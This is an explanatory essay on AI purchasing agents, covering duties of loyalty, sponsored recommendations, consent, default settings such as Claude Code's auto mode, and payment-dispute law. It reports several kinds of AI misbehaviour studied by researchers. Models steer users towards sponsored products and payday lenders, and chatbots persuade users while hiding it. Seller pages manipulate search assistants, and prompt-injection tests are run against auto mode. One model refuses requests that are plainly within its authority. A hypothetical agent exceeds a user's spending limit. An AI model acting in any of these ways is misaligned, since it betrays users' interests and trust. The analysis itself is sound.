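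That defence takes little effort, but the user has to know that she needs it, and it helps less when an agent makes the purchase without showing her the options. Maier and colleagues also do not expect it to help with harmful products. When a user described being in financial distress and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

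These experiments measured what models recommend, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Afterwards, participants tried to name the books the system had promoted. The last column shows their accuracy, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

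| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

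Persuasion had a large effect, and the warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance. But participants the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the persuasion, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. So the experiment gives little evidence that people ended up with worse books, and someone who cares only about welfare could conclude that not much had gone wrong. A fiduciary who did the same would still have breached the duty of loyalty, because the chatbot was pushing books somebody else had selected.

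### Can sellers steer the agent?

Even if the provider takes no commission, sellers can influence its agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed prices, ratings, product order or the wording around products, and found large and predictable shifts in what AI shoppers chose. In other studies, sellers' web pages could make working search assistants promote one company's products and disparage competing ones. Each seller has a reason to try this, but when many do, the assistants recommend every product less often.

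*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operated websites as a person would. The models were highly susceptible to nudges, design features that influence a choice without removing any options. Giving the models more time to reason did not remove the effect, but it changed which nudges worked on them.

A hotel that writes its page to attract AI agents owes the user no loyalty. The provider might still breach its duty of care if it knew about these tricks and did nothing to protect its agent. A duty of loyalty could make the problem worse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that if agents had to ignore ordinary advertising, sellers would put more effort into influencing them.

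### Proposals to make it law

Fiduciary duties do not currently extend to conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). The most direct attempt to change this in the United States is Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act of July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that month that the bill was before a Senate committee and described its duties as "fiduciary-style".

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, covers agents that act for users on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. An agent could not manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way that benefits itself at her expense, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it could not use her data for advertising. The provider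 would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The draft also counts a user who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so she would apparently have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and owe duties to herself.

The hotel booking would probably violate the draft, because the provider gained $60 and the user paid $70 more than she needed to. The draft might allow a commission from the cheapest suitable hotel, since it would not come at her expense. The draft is more lenient than section 8.02 on this point, although, unlike the Restatement, it does not let a user consent to a breach.

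A related rule in the European Union's Digital Markets Act bars certain large platforms from favouring their own products. Genasci Smith and colleagues use it as a model, but it restricts what platforms may do in a market and does not make anyone a user's fiduciary.

### Shareholders and business models

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, so they cannot also be loyal to users when the company can earn more by exploiting them.

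The usual reply is that shareholders are entitled only to profits the company can make lawfully. If the law requires loyalty to users, directors who obey it don't betray shareholders, any more than they do by paying for legally required pollution controls. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients as well as to shareholders, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. This reply seems right about the law, but it doesn't remove the incentive Khan and Pozen describe. A company under pressure from shareholders will probably interpret its duty to users as narrowly as it can.

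Khan and Pozen also objected that the duty would leave business models intact. They found it hard to see what the duty would change if an information fiduciary could still collect people's data and sell targeted advertising. If the duty prohibited those practices, they argued, its supporters should say openly that they were proposing to ban the business. Khan and Pozen feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from structural remedies, such as stronger competition law.

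This objection is weaker against a duty for AI agents, because an agent's provider has a clearer job than a social network does. A user goes to Facebook for many reasons, but she asks an agent to do a specific task, such as finding her a hotel, and a commission interferes with that task. A strict duty would affect how providers make money. Maier and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks of its pilot in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like those in Warner's bill to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. As a structural remedy, the bill would also make large platforms open themselves to competing agents.

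Subscriptions exclude people who cannot afford a monthly fee. Commissions let them use an agent for free, and some of them might reasonably prefer a slightly biased agent to none.

### What loyalty requires when interests are unclear

A provider can't easily promise to act in a user's interest if nobody knows what that interest is. The holiday user might pay $70 more for a quieter room, or she might rather spend the money on restaurants. Models are poor at guessing these preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a test based on 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which the best model working from prompts alone predicted the shopper's next action only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers did.

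Supporters disagree about how much these duties should require. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a meeting where participants discussed whether agents should only avoid harming consumers or must also advance their interests. An agent that tries hard to stay within its authority can also become useless. When the Loyal Agents project tested a model on 47 scenarios, the model sometimes refused requests that were plainly within its authority, citing doubts about authorization that nothing in the scenario supported.

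Much of this uncertainty concerns the duty of care, though, and the duty of loyalty can be clearer. The agent may not know whether the user would prefer the quiet room, but the owner's $60 payment is clearly no reason for her to stay there. A rule forbidding providers to let such payments influence the choice would not require anyone to know her tastes. Honest mistakes about her tastes would fall under the duty of care, which requires only reasonable effort.

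Conflicts of interest can also arise without a bribe. A thousand users may ask the same provider's agents for the last room in a hotel, but only one user can get it. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. Human travel agents face this problem too, and a sensible fiduciary duty would require a fair way to decide who gets the room, such as first come, first served.

An agent may also act for both sides of a sale. Amazon's shopping assistant helps customers choose products, many of which Amazon itself sells. Agency law allows a person to act for both buyer and seller if he tells each about the other, discloses whatever would reasonably affect their decisions and deals fairly with both. A shopper who knows that the assistant is Amazon's has only part of this information. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell users how the assistant weighs the company's profit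 against their interests.

### Catching a breach

The holiday user would probably never discover the $870 hotel. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that breaches of loyalty are usually invisible to the user and cost her little each time, so private lawsuits would not stop them. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Warner's draft would have the Commission count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, so a company that overcharged a million people by $70 each could face a large fine.

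Disloyalty is in one way easier to detect in software than in a person. An investigator can give an agent the same request a hundred times with the commission and a hundred times without it, then compare the hotels it picks, which nobody can do with a human travel agent. Desai and Riedl similarly expect software to allow better monitoring than is possible between people.

The investigator would need access to the agent as the provider runs it, including any hidden instructions, and would have to measure carefully. When Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce the flight experiment, their results showed models recommending the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, because the AI model grading the answers had been running out of space before it gave a verdict. A regulator that made the same mistake could have concluded that a heavily biased agent was almost perfectly loyal.

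### When the user agrees to the conflict

Fiduciary duties do not eliminate the role of consent, because a principal can usually permit what would otherwise be disloyal. Some legal scholars, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, regard the duties as terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained, which suggests that they may also agree to different terms. A user might want to do so, for example by knowingly choosing an AI agent that is free to use but earns commissions, as people have long done with human travel agents.

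But section 8.06 of the Restatement makes this consent much harder to obtain than agreement to terms of service. The agent must act in good faith and deal fairly with the principal. He must disclose the facts that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't want to. Her consent must also cover a specific act or a type of act that she could expect.

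Suppose the holiday agent's terms include the sentence "We may receive compensation from our partners." Clicking to accept those terms would probably fail this test. The user can't tell from that sentence that the compensation affects which hotel the agent picks, how large the compensation is, or whether she will pay more as a result. The provider also knows that hardly anyone will read it, so it is hard to argue that the provider has dealt fairly with her.

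A click could count as consent if the agent disclosed the conflict first. Before booking, it could tell the user that the $940 hotel pays the provider $60, that a similar hotel on the same beach costs $870 and pays the provider nothing, and that she can have either. If she then chooses the $940 hotel, perhaps because she likes the pool, she has consented to the conflict about as well as anyone does. She could also consent in advance to a type of transaction, for example by letting the agent accept commissions of up to 5% whenever no comparable hotel is cheaper. She would not have seen the bookings this covers, but she would know what the permission could cost her.

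Even good disclosure may not be enough if the agent then tries to influence the user's answer. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot was nearly as persuasive with a warning and clear labels as without them. The requirement of fair dealing can be read to prohibit such influence, so a provider that discloses a hotel's commission would still be barred from having its agent talk the user into booking that hotel.

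The provider also has a conflict of interest when it writes the disclosure. An agent that favors the hotel that pays a commission may compare it with a poor alternative or leave out the price, as some models did in the flight experiment. Code outside the model could add the commission to every offer, just as a payment service can enforce a spending limit. It is harder to guarantee that the agent has looked for the $870 hotel, and the value of the user's consent to the $940 one depends on how well the agent searched.

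## Can well-chosen defaults do what consent cannot?

Even an honest disclosure of a hotel's commission protects the holiday user only if she reads it. A default is a setting or rule that applies unless someone changes it, so it can protect her even if she doesn't notice it. If her agent had unticked optional data-sharing boxes by default, the booking site's "partners" would not have received her details.

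### Why people keep defaults

The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company where, until April 1998, employees had to sign up for the 401(k) plan, a retirement account funded from their pay. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund, but they could change the amount or leave at any time. Among employees with three to fifteen months' service, 86% of those hired under the new rule took part, compared with 37% of those hired the year before.

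The default also affected how much people saved. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only about 10% of other participants chose. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would otherwise have joined at a different rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. So although more than twice as many people were saving, average saving across all new employees rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

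*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) reviews why people keep defaults. Changing one takes effort, and people put off decisions they find difficult. They also tend to regret a bad result less if it came from doing nothing. Some take the default as advice, as Madrian and Shea think many employees did with the company's choice of fund. Willis cites an experiment that removed these causes. Participants could reject the default easily and at no cost, had to decide on the spot, and had no reason to take the default as advice. Under these conditions, the default had little or no effect on what they chose.

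Later research found that automatic enrolment adds less to people's long-run savings than early studies suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. The average gain was 2.6% of income when estimated with methods like those of the early studies, but only 0.6% after accounting for later events. Employees who had to sign up themselves raised their contributions over time, and people who left their jobs cashed out 42% of their balances. Many employees also refused the yearly increases, and in a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one.

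Part of this shrinkage is reassuring, because it means people who started with a poor default often corrected it. But they had years to do so. If an agent's default lets it delete a user's emails permanently, she can't get them back by choosing a better setting next year.

### When a company profits from changing the default

Employers and pension companies generally benefit when employees stay enrolled, but a bank can lose money when its customers keep a protective default. Willis's main example is the overdraft. American banks commonly let customers overspend with a debit card, then charged them a fee. In a sample of banks from 2006, the median debit overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a loan repaid in a week, that is an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew most often paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

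In 2010, US regulators changed the default for overdraft coverage. Banks could charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card purchases only if the customer had signed up for coverage. The regulators cited the pension research and expected most people to stay with the default. They also required banks to present the choice in a separate notice and get the customer's active consent.

Banks mostly followed the letter of these rules and still persuaded many customers to sign up. They stationed staff at cash machines and telephoned people who often overdrew. Some made customers accept or decline before using online banking, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed.

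At a group of large banks, only 15% of accounts had signed up for overdraft coverage by the end of 2010, so the default held for most customers. But it often didn't hold for the people regulators most wanted to protect. At one large bank, 53% of customers who had overdrawn at least ten times a year signed up, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. In a 2012 survey of people who had recently paid an overdraft fee, more than half did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

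Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a company strongly opposes it and can reach customers while they decide, and the customers are confused by the choice and unsure what they want. The company's profit is crucial. When another rule required credit card companies to get customers' consent before charging them for exceeding their credit limit, most companies made little effort to get it, because the law also capped the fees and left too little to gain. So a default reliably protects people only where the company has little to gain from getting them to opt out, and the law may first have to remove the profit.

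Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, views the overdraft reform more favourably than Willis does, finding from data on banks across the United States that it made consumers better off. Both could be right if the rule helped customers overall but did less for those who overdrew most. Willis also accepts that her evidence doesn't show whether the people who signed up were worse off. Sarin prefers warnings, such as a text message when a customer is about to incur a fee, to bans on expensive products. An agent's approval prompt before a costly step is similar, but it works only if prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

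People can also abandon a default without any pressure from a company. In *Rethinking Nudge* (2020), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that the effort of changing a setting keeps people on the default, but the effort of learning whether the change is wise may not. Someone who finds that question too hard to research can still guess and change the setting.

This is a particular problem for AI agents because a user can change an agent's permissions with one keystroke but may need expertise to understand what she has allowed. Claude Code used to ask before running most commands. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

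### Penalty defaults

Lawmakers sometimes want people to replace a default. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults", which are terms that the better-informed party will dislike, so that it has to reveal what it knows to get different ones.

One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill its lost profits, because the millers had not made clear that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. Under this rule, a miller who wants full compensation has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

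The provider of an AI agent is usually better informed than the user. It knows which hotels pay it a commission and can find out which purchases its agent cannot reverse. The law could make the provider bear the loss on a non-refundable fare unless the agent told the user, before buying, that she couldn't get her money back. The provider would then have a good reason to tell her, and she could make an informed choice.

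A provider might try to avoid this rule by writing "some purchases may be non-refundable" in its terms of service. The law would therefore have to specify what counts as telling the user, much as agency law requires specific disclosure before a principal can consent to an agent's disloyalty. Even then, a penalty default only gets the provider to disclose the information. If the user approves the purchase without reading the prompt, the provider avoids the loss even though she is no better informed.

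### What current agents do by default

Providers have already made many of these choices, as when ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without asking in Michael and Roesner's test.

Anthropic describes Claude Code's settings in detail. The table compares manual mode, the old default, with auto mode, the new default, in which an AI reviewer decides instead of the user.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
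|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The agent usually goes ahead. | The reviewer applies special rules to passwords and confidential data. |
| Changing files | The agent asks. | The agent goes ahead if the reviewer considers the change safe. |
| Deleting | The agent asks. | The reviewer blocks deletions it considers destructive or irreversible. |
| Sending data elsewhere | The agent usually asks. | The reviewer is meant never to approve leaks of code or passwords. |

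Anthropic's announcement of the new default includes no separate rule for spending money. The omission matters little for an agent that writes software, but Anthropic has since extended auto mode to most of its Claude apps, whose users may want help with shopping or travel.

Auto mode, the new default, follows users' refusals more strictly than their permissions. Users' rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply, and according to Anthropic, they take effect before the reviewer considers the action. But auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer.

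### Anthropic's change of default

Auto mode began as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing prompts "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments, where mistakes could do less damage.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud service, which Anthropic said would give administrators time to review the change. Newer versions have since started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode regardless of plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most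 Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic mainly argues that the automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. It can also argue that many users were already switching off the checks, so the realistic alternative to auto mode was often no review. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks. Anthropic adds that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most productive developers were the ones who switched it on.

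An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned gives weaker support for the new default. None of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves.

The software firm makandra objects in *Auto Mode in Claude Code* that an AI reviewer whose decisions can vary cannot be as safe as a person who inspects every request thoroughly, though it accepts that people are slow at this and tend to click through. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that security teams now have to trust the reviewer to recognize when a person should decide. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but under the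 new default they have to remember to do so.

The change also weakens the case that users have consented to the reviewer. A user can authorize an automated reviewer's decisions by knowingly switching it on, but she hasn't done so if she merely finds it switched on. Anthropic shows her a notice, but she may dismiss it as readily as she would a cookie banner. The new default therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on her having chosen it.

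### What could justify a default nobody chose?

One possible justification for a default is that most users want it. As Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar explain, economists who study law have traditionally favoured such defaults because fewer people then need to change them. But what people choose depends on the default they start with. Few employees in Madrian and Shea's study saved 3% of their pay until the company made that the default. A provider therefore learns little about what users want by counting how many keep its settings.

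Another possibility is to set defaults to what users would want if they understood the options, which can differ from what they actually choose. More than three-quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee, yet many had signed up for overdraft coverage. What an informed user would choose isn't consent, just as a correct prediction of her answer isn't. But some setting has to apply before she makes a choice, and it would be odd to pick one she would reject if she understood it. However, the provider usually decides what an informed user would want, and a provider that earns commissions may too easily conclude that she wouldn't mind them.

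It takes less knowledge of users to choose the default that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the user would object to an action, that going ahead against her wishes would cost her *L*, and that asking would cost her *c* in time and annoyance. If she pays attention to the question, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

For a seat she can change free of charge, the loss from a wrong choice, *L*, is close to zero, so the agent should choose one without asking. For a $600 non-refundable fare, a 5% chance that she would object gives an expected loss of $30, which is more than most people's time is worth for the half minute it takes to answer a question. Even if the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $6, so the provider can badly misjudge her preferences and still be right to have the agent ask.

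### Can she undo it?

Reversibility is a useful criterion because a user who can undo an action usually loses only the time and effort of undoing it. Anthropic's reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it gave the lowest score to fully reversible changes in the user's own workspace and the highest to irreversible damage across a whole company.

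If an agent used reversibility alone to decide when to ask, it would ask too often. It can't unsend an email asking a hotel about its rooms, but few users would want a prompt for each one. The criterion can also miss serious harms. An agent that reads a private file leaves the file unchanged, but it might later reveal what it read. A user can also reverse only what she notices, and she may not notice the pre-ticked box. The formula also leaves out losses to other people, such as a friend whose passport number the agent sends to an airline.

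The safest default is to clear the data-sharing box. A user can sign up for the partners' offers later, but once her details are shared, she may never get them back from every company that received them. The agent should ask her whether to buy the non-refundable fare, because buying it could cost her hundreds of dollars and waiting could mean losing the price.

A default that clears the data-sharing box might hold better than the overdraft rule did, because the booking site that profits from sharing data deals with the agent and has little chance to talk the user into changing her settings. The agent's provider, however, can reach her whenever she opens the app. If the site paid the provider for each user who agreed to share her details, the provider would have the same reason as the banks to keep asking until she said yes. A ban on such payments would remove that reason, much as the cap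 on credit card fees did.

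## Which acts should stay off limits whatever the user agrees to?

A substantive limit, unlike a default, holds whatever the user agrees to. The law already has many such limits. Some allow only the user herself to perform an act. Others cancel terms she has accepted, restrict what companies may do with her data, or determine who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

### Acts a person has to do herself

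People can delegate most legal acts. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement of Agency, if the law does not allow a person to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it does not count as that person's own.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 has an unusually clear list of such acts. When an adult can no longer make their own decisions, the Act lets a court, or someone the adult appointed in advance, make many of them. But nobody can use the Act to consent to marriage or sexual relations on the adult's behalf, agree to the adoption of their child or cast their vote.

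For other acts, the law requires formalities or limits what a stand-in can do. A voter in Great Britain can appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be eligible to vote and can act for at most four people. Most US states require both partners to attend their wedding, but Montana lets both send stand-ins if one of them lives there or is on active military duty. In England and most US states, someone else may sign a will for a person who can't hold a pen, but only in her presence and at her direction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software make contracts, does not apply to wills. California lets a patient appoint someone to make her medical decisions, but that person cannot consent to sterilization or psychosurgery for her.

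An AI agent can still do much of the preparation. It can compare candidates' policies, draft a will or fill in the application for a marriage licence, as long as the user then casts the vote, signs the will or attends the wedding.

These rules exist for different reasons. A will takes effect when the only person who could explain it is dead, so a witnessed signature is valuable evidence that she meant it. A vote gives a person some power over everyone else. A friend acting as a proxy controls a few extra votes, but a provider whose agents voted on behalf of ten million people could decide an election. Even if each of those people trusted her own agent completely, the result would be unfair to the rest of the country.

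Such rules are hardest on people who find it difficult to act in person. The law can sometimes help them without letting someone else make the decision. For example, US federal law lets voters who need assistance because of blindness, disability or illiteracy choose their own helper, as long as the helper isn't their employer or a representative of their union.

### Terms that do not bind her

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. She cannot give up this protection by clicking "I agree". The rest of the contract normally remains binding. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal for new consumer rules, cites a review that found the directive still necessary.

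The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that irrevocably bind a consumer to conditions she had no real opportunity to read before entering the contract. The airline's terms could qualify, because the holiday agent accepted them without showing them to the user. The airline might argue that she had an opportunity because her agent could read every word in a second, but that would be a poor reason to bind her unless the agent had also told her about anything unusual.

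Agents could also weaken the directive because it protects consumers only from terms they did not individually negotiate. If an agent bargains with a hotel over its cancellation fee, the hotel could argue that the user negotiated the clause and has lost her protection against it, even though she never knew about the bargaining.

The directive also doesn't let courts review whether a price is fair if the contract states it in plain language, so it wouldn't help a user whose agent overpaid. In the United States, courts can refuse to enforce "unconscionable" terms, but they usually require both an unfair process and a very one-sided result.

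### Data the task does not need

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company must limit the personal data it collects to what is necessary for its purposes, even if people have consented to more. An airline may need the holiday user's passport number for an international flight, but the booking site's advertising partners do not need it for anything she asked for. The weakness is that the company chooses the purposes. If the site lists advertising as a purpose and gets valid consent for it, it can justify collecting more.

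Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026, limits what a consumer's consent can authorize. A business may collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. It may collect sensitive data, such as health information, only if strictly necessary for that purpose, and it may not sell that data even if the consumer consents.

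This test suits AI agents because the user's instruction describes the service she wants. If she mentions a heart condition so that the agent will find a hotel with a lift, the provider could not sell her diagnosis to an insurer, even with her consent. But the Maryland law doesn't treat a disclosure as a sale if the consumer directs it or intentionally uses the company to interact with someone else. Much of an agent's work involves passing information to other companies, so a provider could try to claim this exception for many of its disclosures.

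Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if the law authorizes them, if a contract with the person requires them or if she explicitly consents. But if the company relies on consent or a contract, she keeps the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. For example, if an insurer's software rejects the holiday user because of her heart condition, she can ask for a person to reconsider, even if she agreed to the automated process. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording the article to make it easier for companies to rely on a contract.

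It is less clear whether Article 22 covers decisions by the user's own agent. Booking a hotel has legal effects because the user then owes money, but she also asked for the booking. The contract exception would usually apply, and a right to human review is of little use once the agent has made a non-refundable booking.

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A user cannot waive this ban by accepting terms of service. Talking someone into a different e-book probably wouldn't cause significant harm, but steering a person in financial distress towards a payday loan might.

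Most of the Act has little to do with shopping agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputed charges, notes that the Act does not list them as stand-alone high-risk systems. The duties for listed systems will not apply until December 2027. But the Act already requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

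### Europe's proposed rule for agents that buy

In the United States, the EU and the UK, Chargeflow found no law in force written specifically for purchases by AI agents. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would be the first. Its Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers.

In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the law firm William Fry explains that Article 26 would require a consumer first using an agent to choose whether it asks her to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a maximum price, or none. She could change her choice at any time. The proposal's recitals add that she would keep all her consumer rights even if she let the agent act entirely alone.

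The user could not, however, switch off every confirmation. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask her to confirm. In the $940 hotel case, she could still accept the provider's $60 commission, but she could not agree in advance not to be told about it. William Fry compares this with a duty of loyalty and notes that an agent funded by commissions would have to ask in situations where one funded by subscriptions could act alone.

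This would give providers a good reason to avoid commissions. But if most hotels pay them, users of free agents will face repeated prompts and may soon stop reading them. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights criticizes the proposal more broadly for leaving too much responsibility with users. The law professor Christoph Busch is more positive. In comments in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he welcomes the rules on shopping agents because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act covers them. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not help Kolt's user, who asked an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

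The proposal could change a lot before it becomes law because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply twelve months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

### The $4,200 holiday

Suppose the agent ignores the user's $3,000 limit and books flights for $1,700 and a non-refundable hotel for $2,500. The user discovers the $4,200 total on her statement. The airline and the hotel are ready to provide what the agent booked. A human assistant would owe her the extra $1,200, but software can't pay, so she turns to her bank.

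If she paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes this standard of authority as broad enough to arguably cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. The hotel received valid card details and knew nothing about the $3,000 limit. If the user went on the holiday, she would also find it hard to argue that she received no benefit.

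The Act also lets her dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She normally has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge. This would help if the hotel were closed or gave her a worse room than the agent had booked, but much less if the hotel provided what the agent had booked and she had never wanted it. She could try refusing the room before the trip, but the hotel would cite its no-refund terms.

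A debit card would probably leave her worse off. Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone else starts it without the consumer's actual authority and she gets no benefit from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The agent had no actual authority to go over the limit, but the rule excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

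According to Chargeflow, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, gives the example of a consumer who lends her card to a relative or co-worker. If that person spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable. If a thief had stolen the card and she had reported it within two business days, she would lose at most $50. The rule makes some sense from the bank's side, since the bank can't see how much she allowed the other person to spend.

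Neither rule mentions AI agents, and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on them in November 2026. It is unsettled whether an agent is a "person" under Regulation E, but either way, a transfer it makes may not count as unauthorized. If the law treats the agent or its provider as a person, the user gave that person access to her account. A transfer is also unauthorized only if someone else starts it, so if the agent is legally her tool, she made the transfer herself.

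Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, no agreement can waive the rights the Act gives consumers. But this doesn't help the user much, because the exception for people she gave access to removes the right she would need. Making a right impossible to waive protects people only in the situations that right covers.

Card networks have started to add their own rules. Visa's October 2026 rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for anything an agent's payment provider does, though it sets no new procedure for disputes. American Express, by contrast, has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. The holiday user might therefore lose $1,200 with a Visa card and nothing with an American Express card, depending on how American Express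 defines an error.

In the EU, the 2015 Payment Services Directive still governs disputes over whether a payment was authorized in December 2026, although negotiators agreed on a replacement in November 2025. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she and her bank agreed on. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. Showing that someone used her card is not always enough to prove that she consented.

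The directive has no equivalent of the American exception for people she gave access to. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank might argue that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent. She also has to confirm the amount and recipient of many online payments, for example in her bank's app. If she taps "approve" on a €2,500 hotel, she has authorized the payment, even if she had forgotten about the flights.

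Some payments are exempt from this check, and whether they are authorized then depends on what counts as consent. If the agreed form of consent is a digital token and the agent used a valid one, the payment looks authorized. If her consent is the instruction to spend no more than €3,000, it did not cover the hotel payment. Chargeflow describes the same uncertainty in the UK, whose payment rules derive from the EU directive. The UK Treasury asked for views on agent payments in July 2026 but had not published its response by mid-November.

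A lesser-known refund rule in the directive might also help her. For payments made through the seller, a payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if she authorized the payment without knowing the exact amount and it came to more than she could reasonably have expected. These conditions fit her case well if the authorization was her instruction to the agent, but she has no claim if it was the agent's click at the checkout, because the screen showed the exact amount.

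### Should the provider pay?

It makes more sense for the user to bring a claim against the provider than the bank, since the provider's agent broke the limit. Goodwin thinks the law between users and their banks is largely settled, and that disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them carry the greater legal risk.

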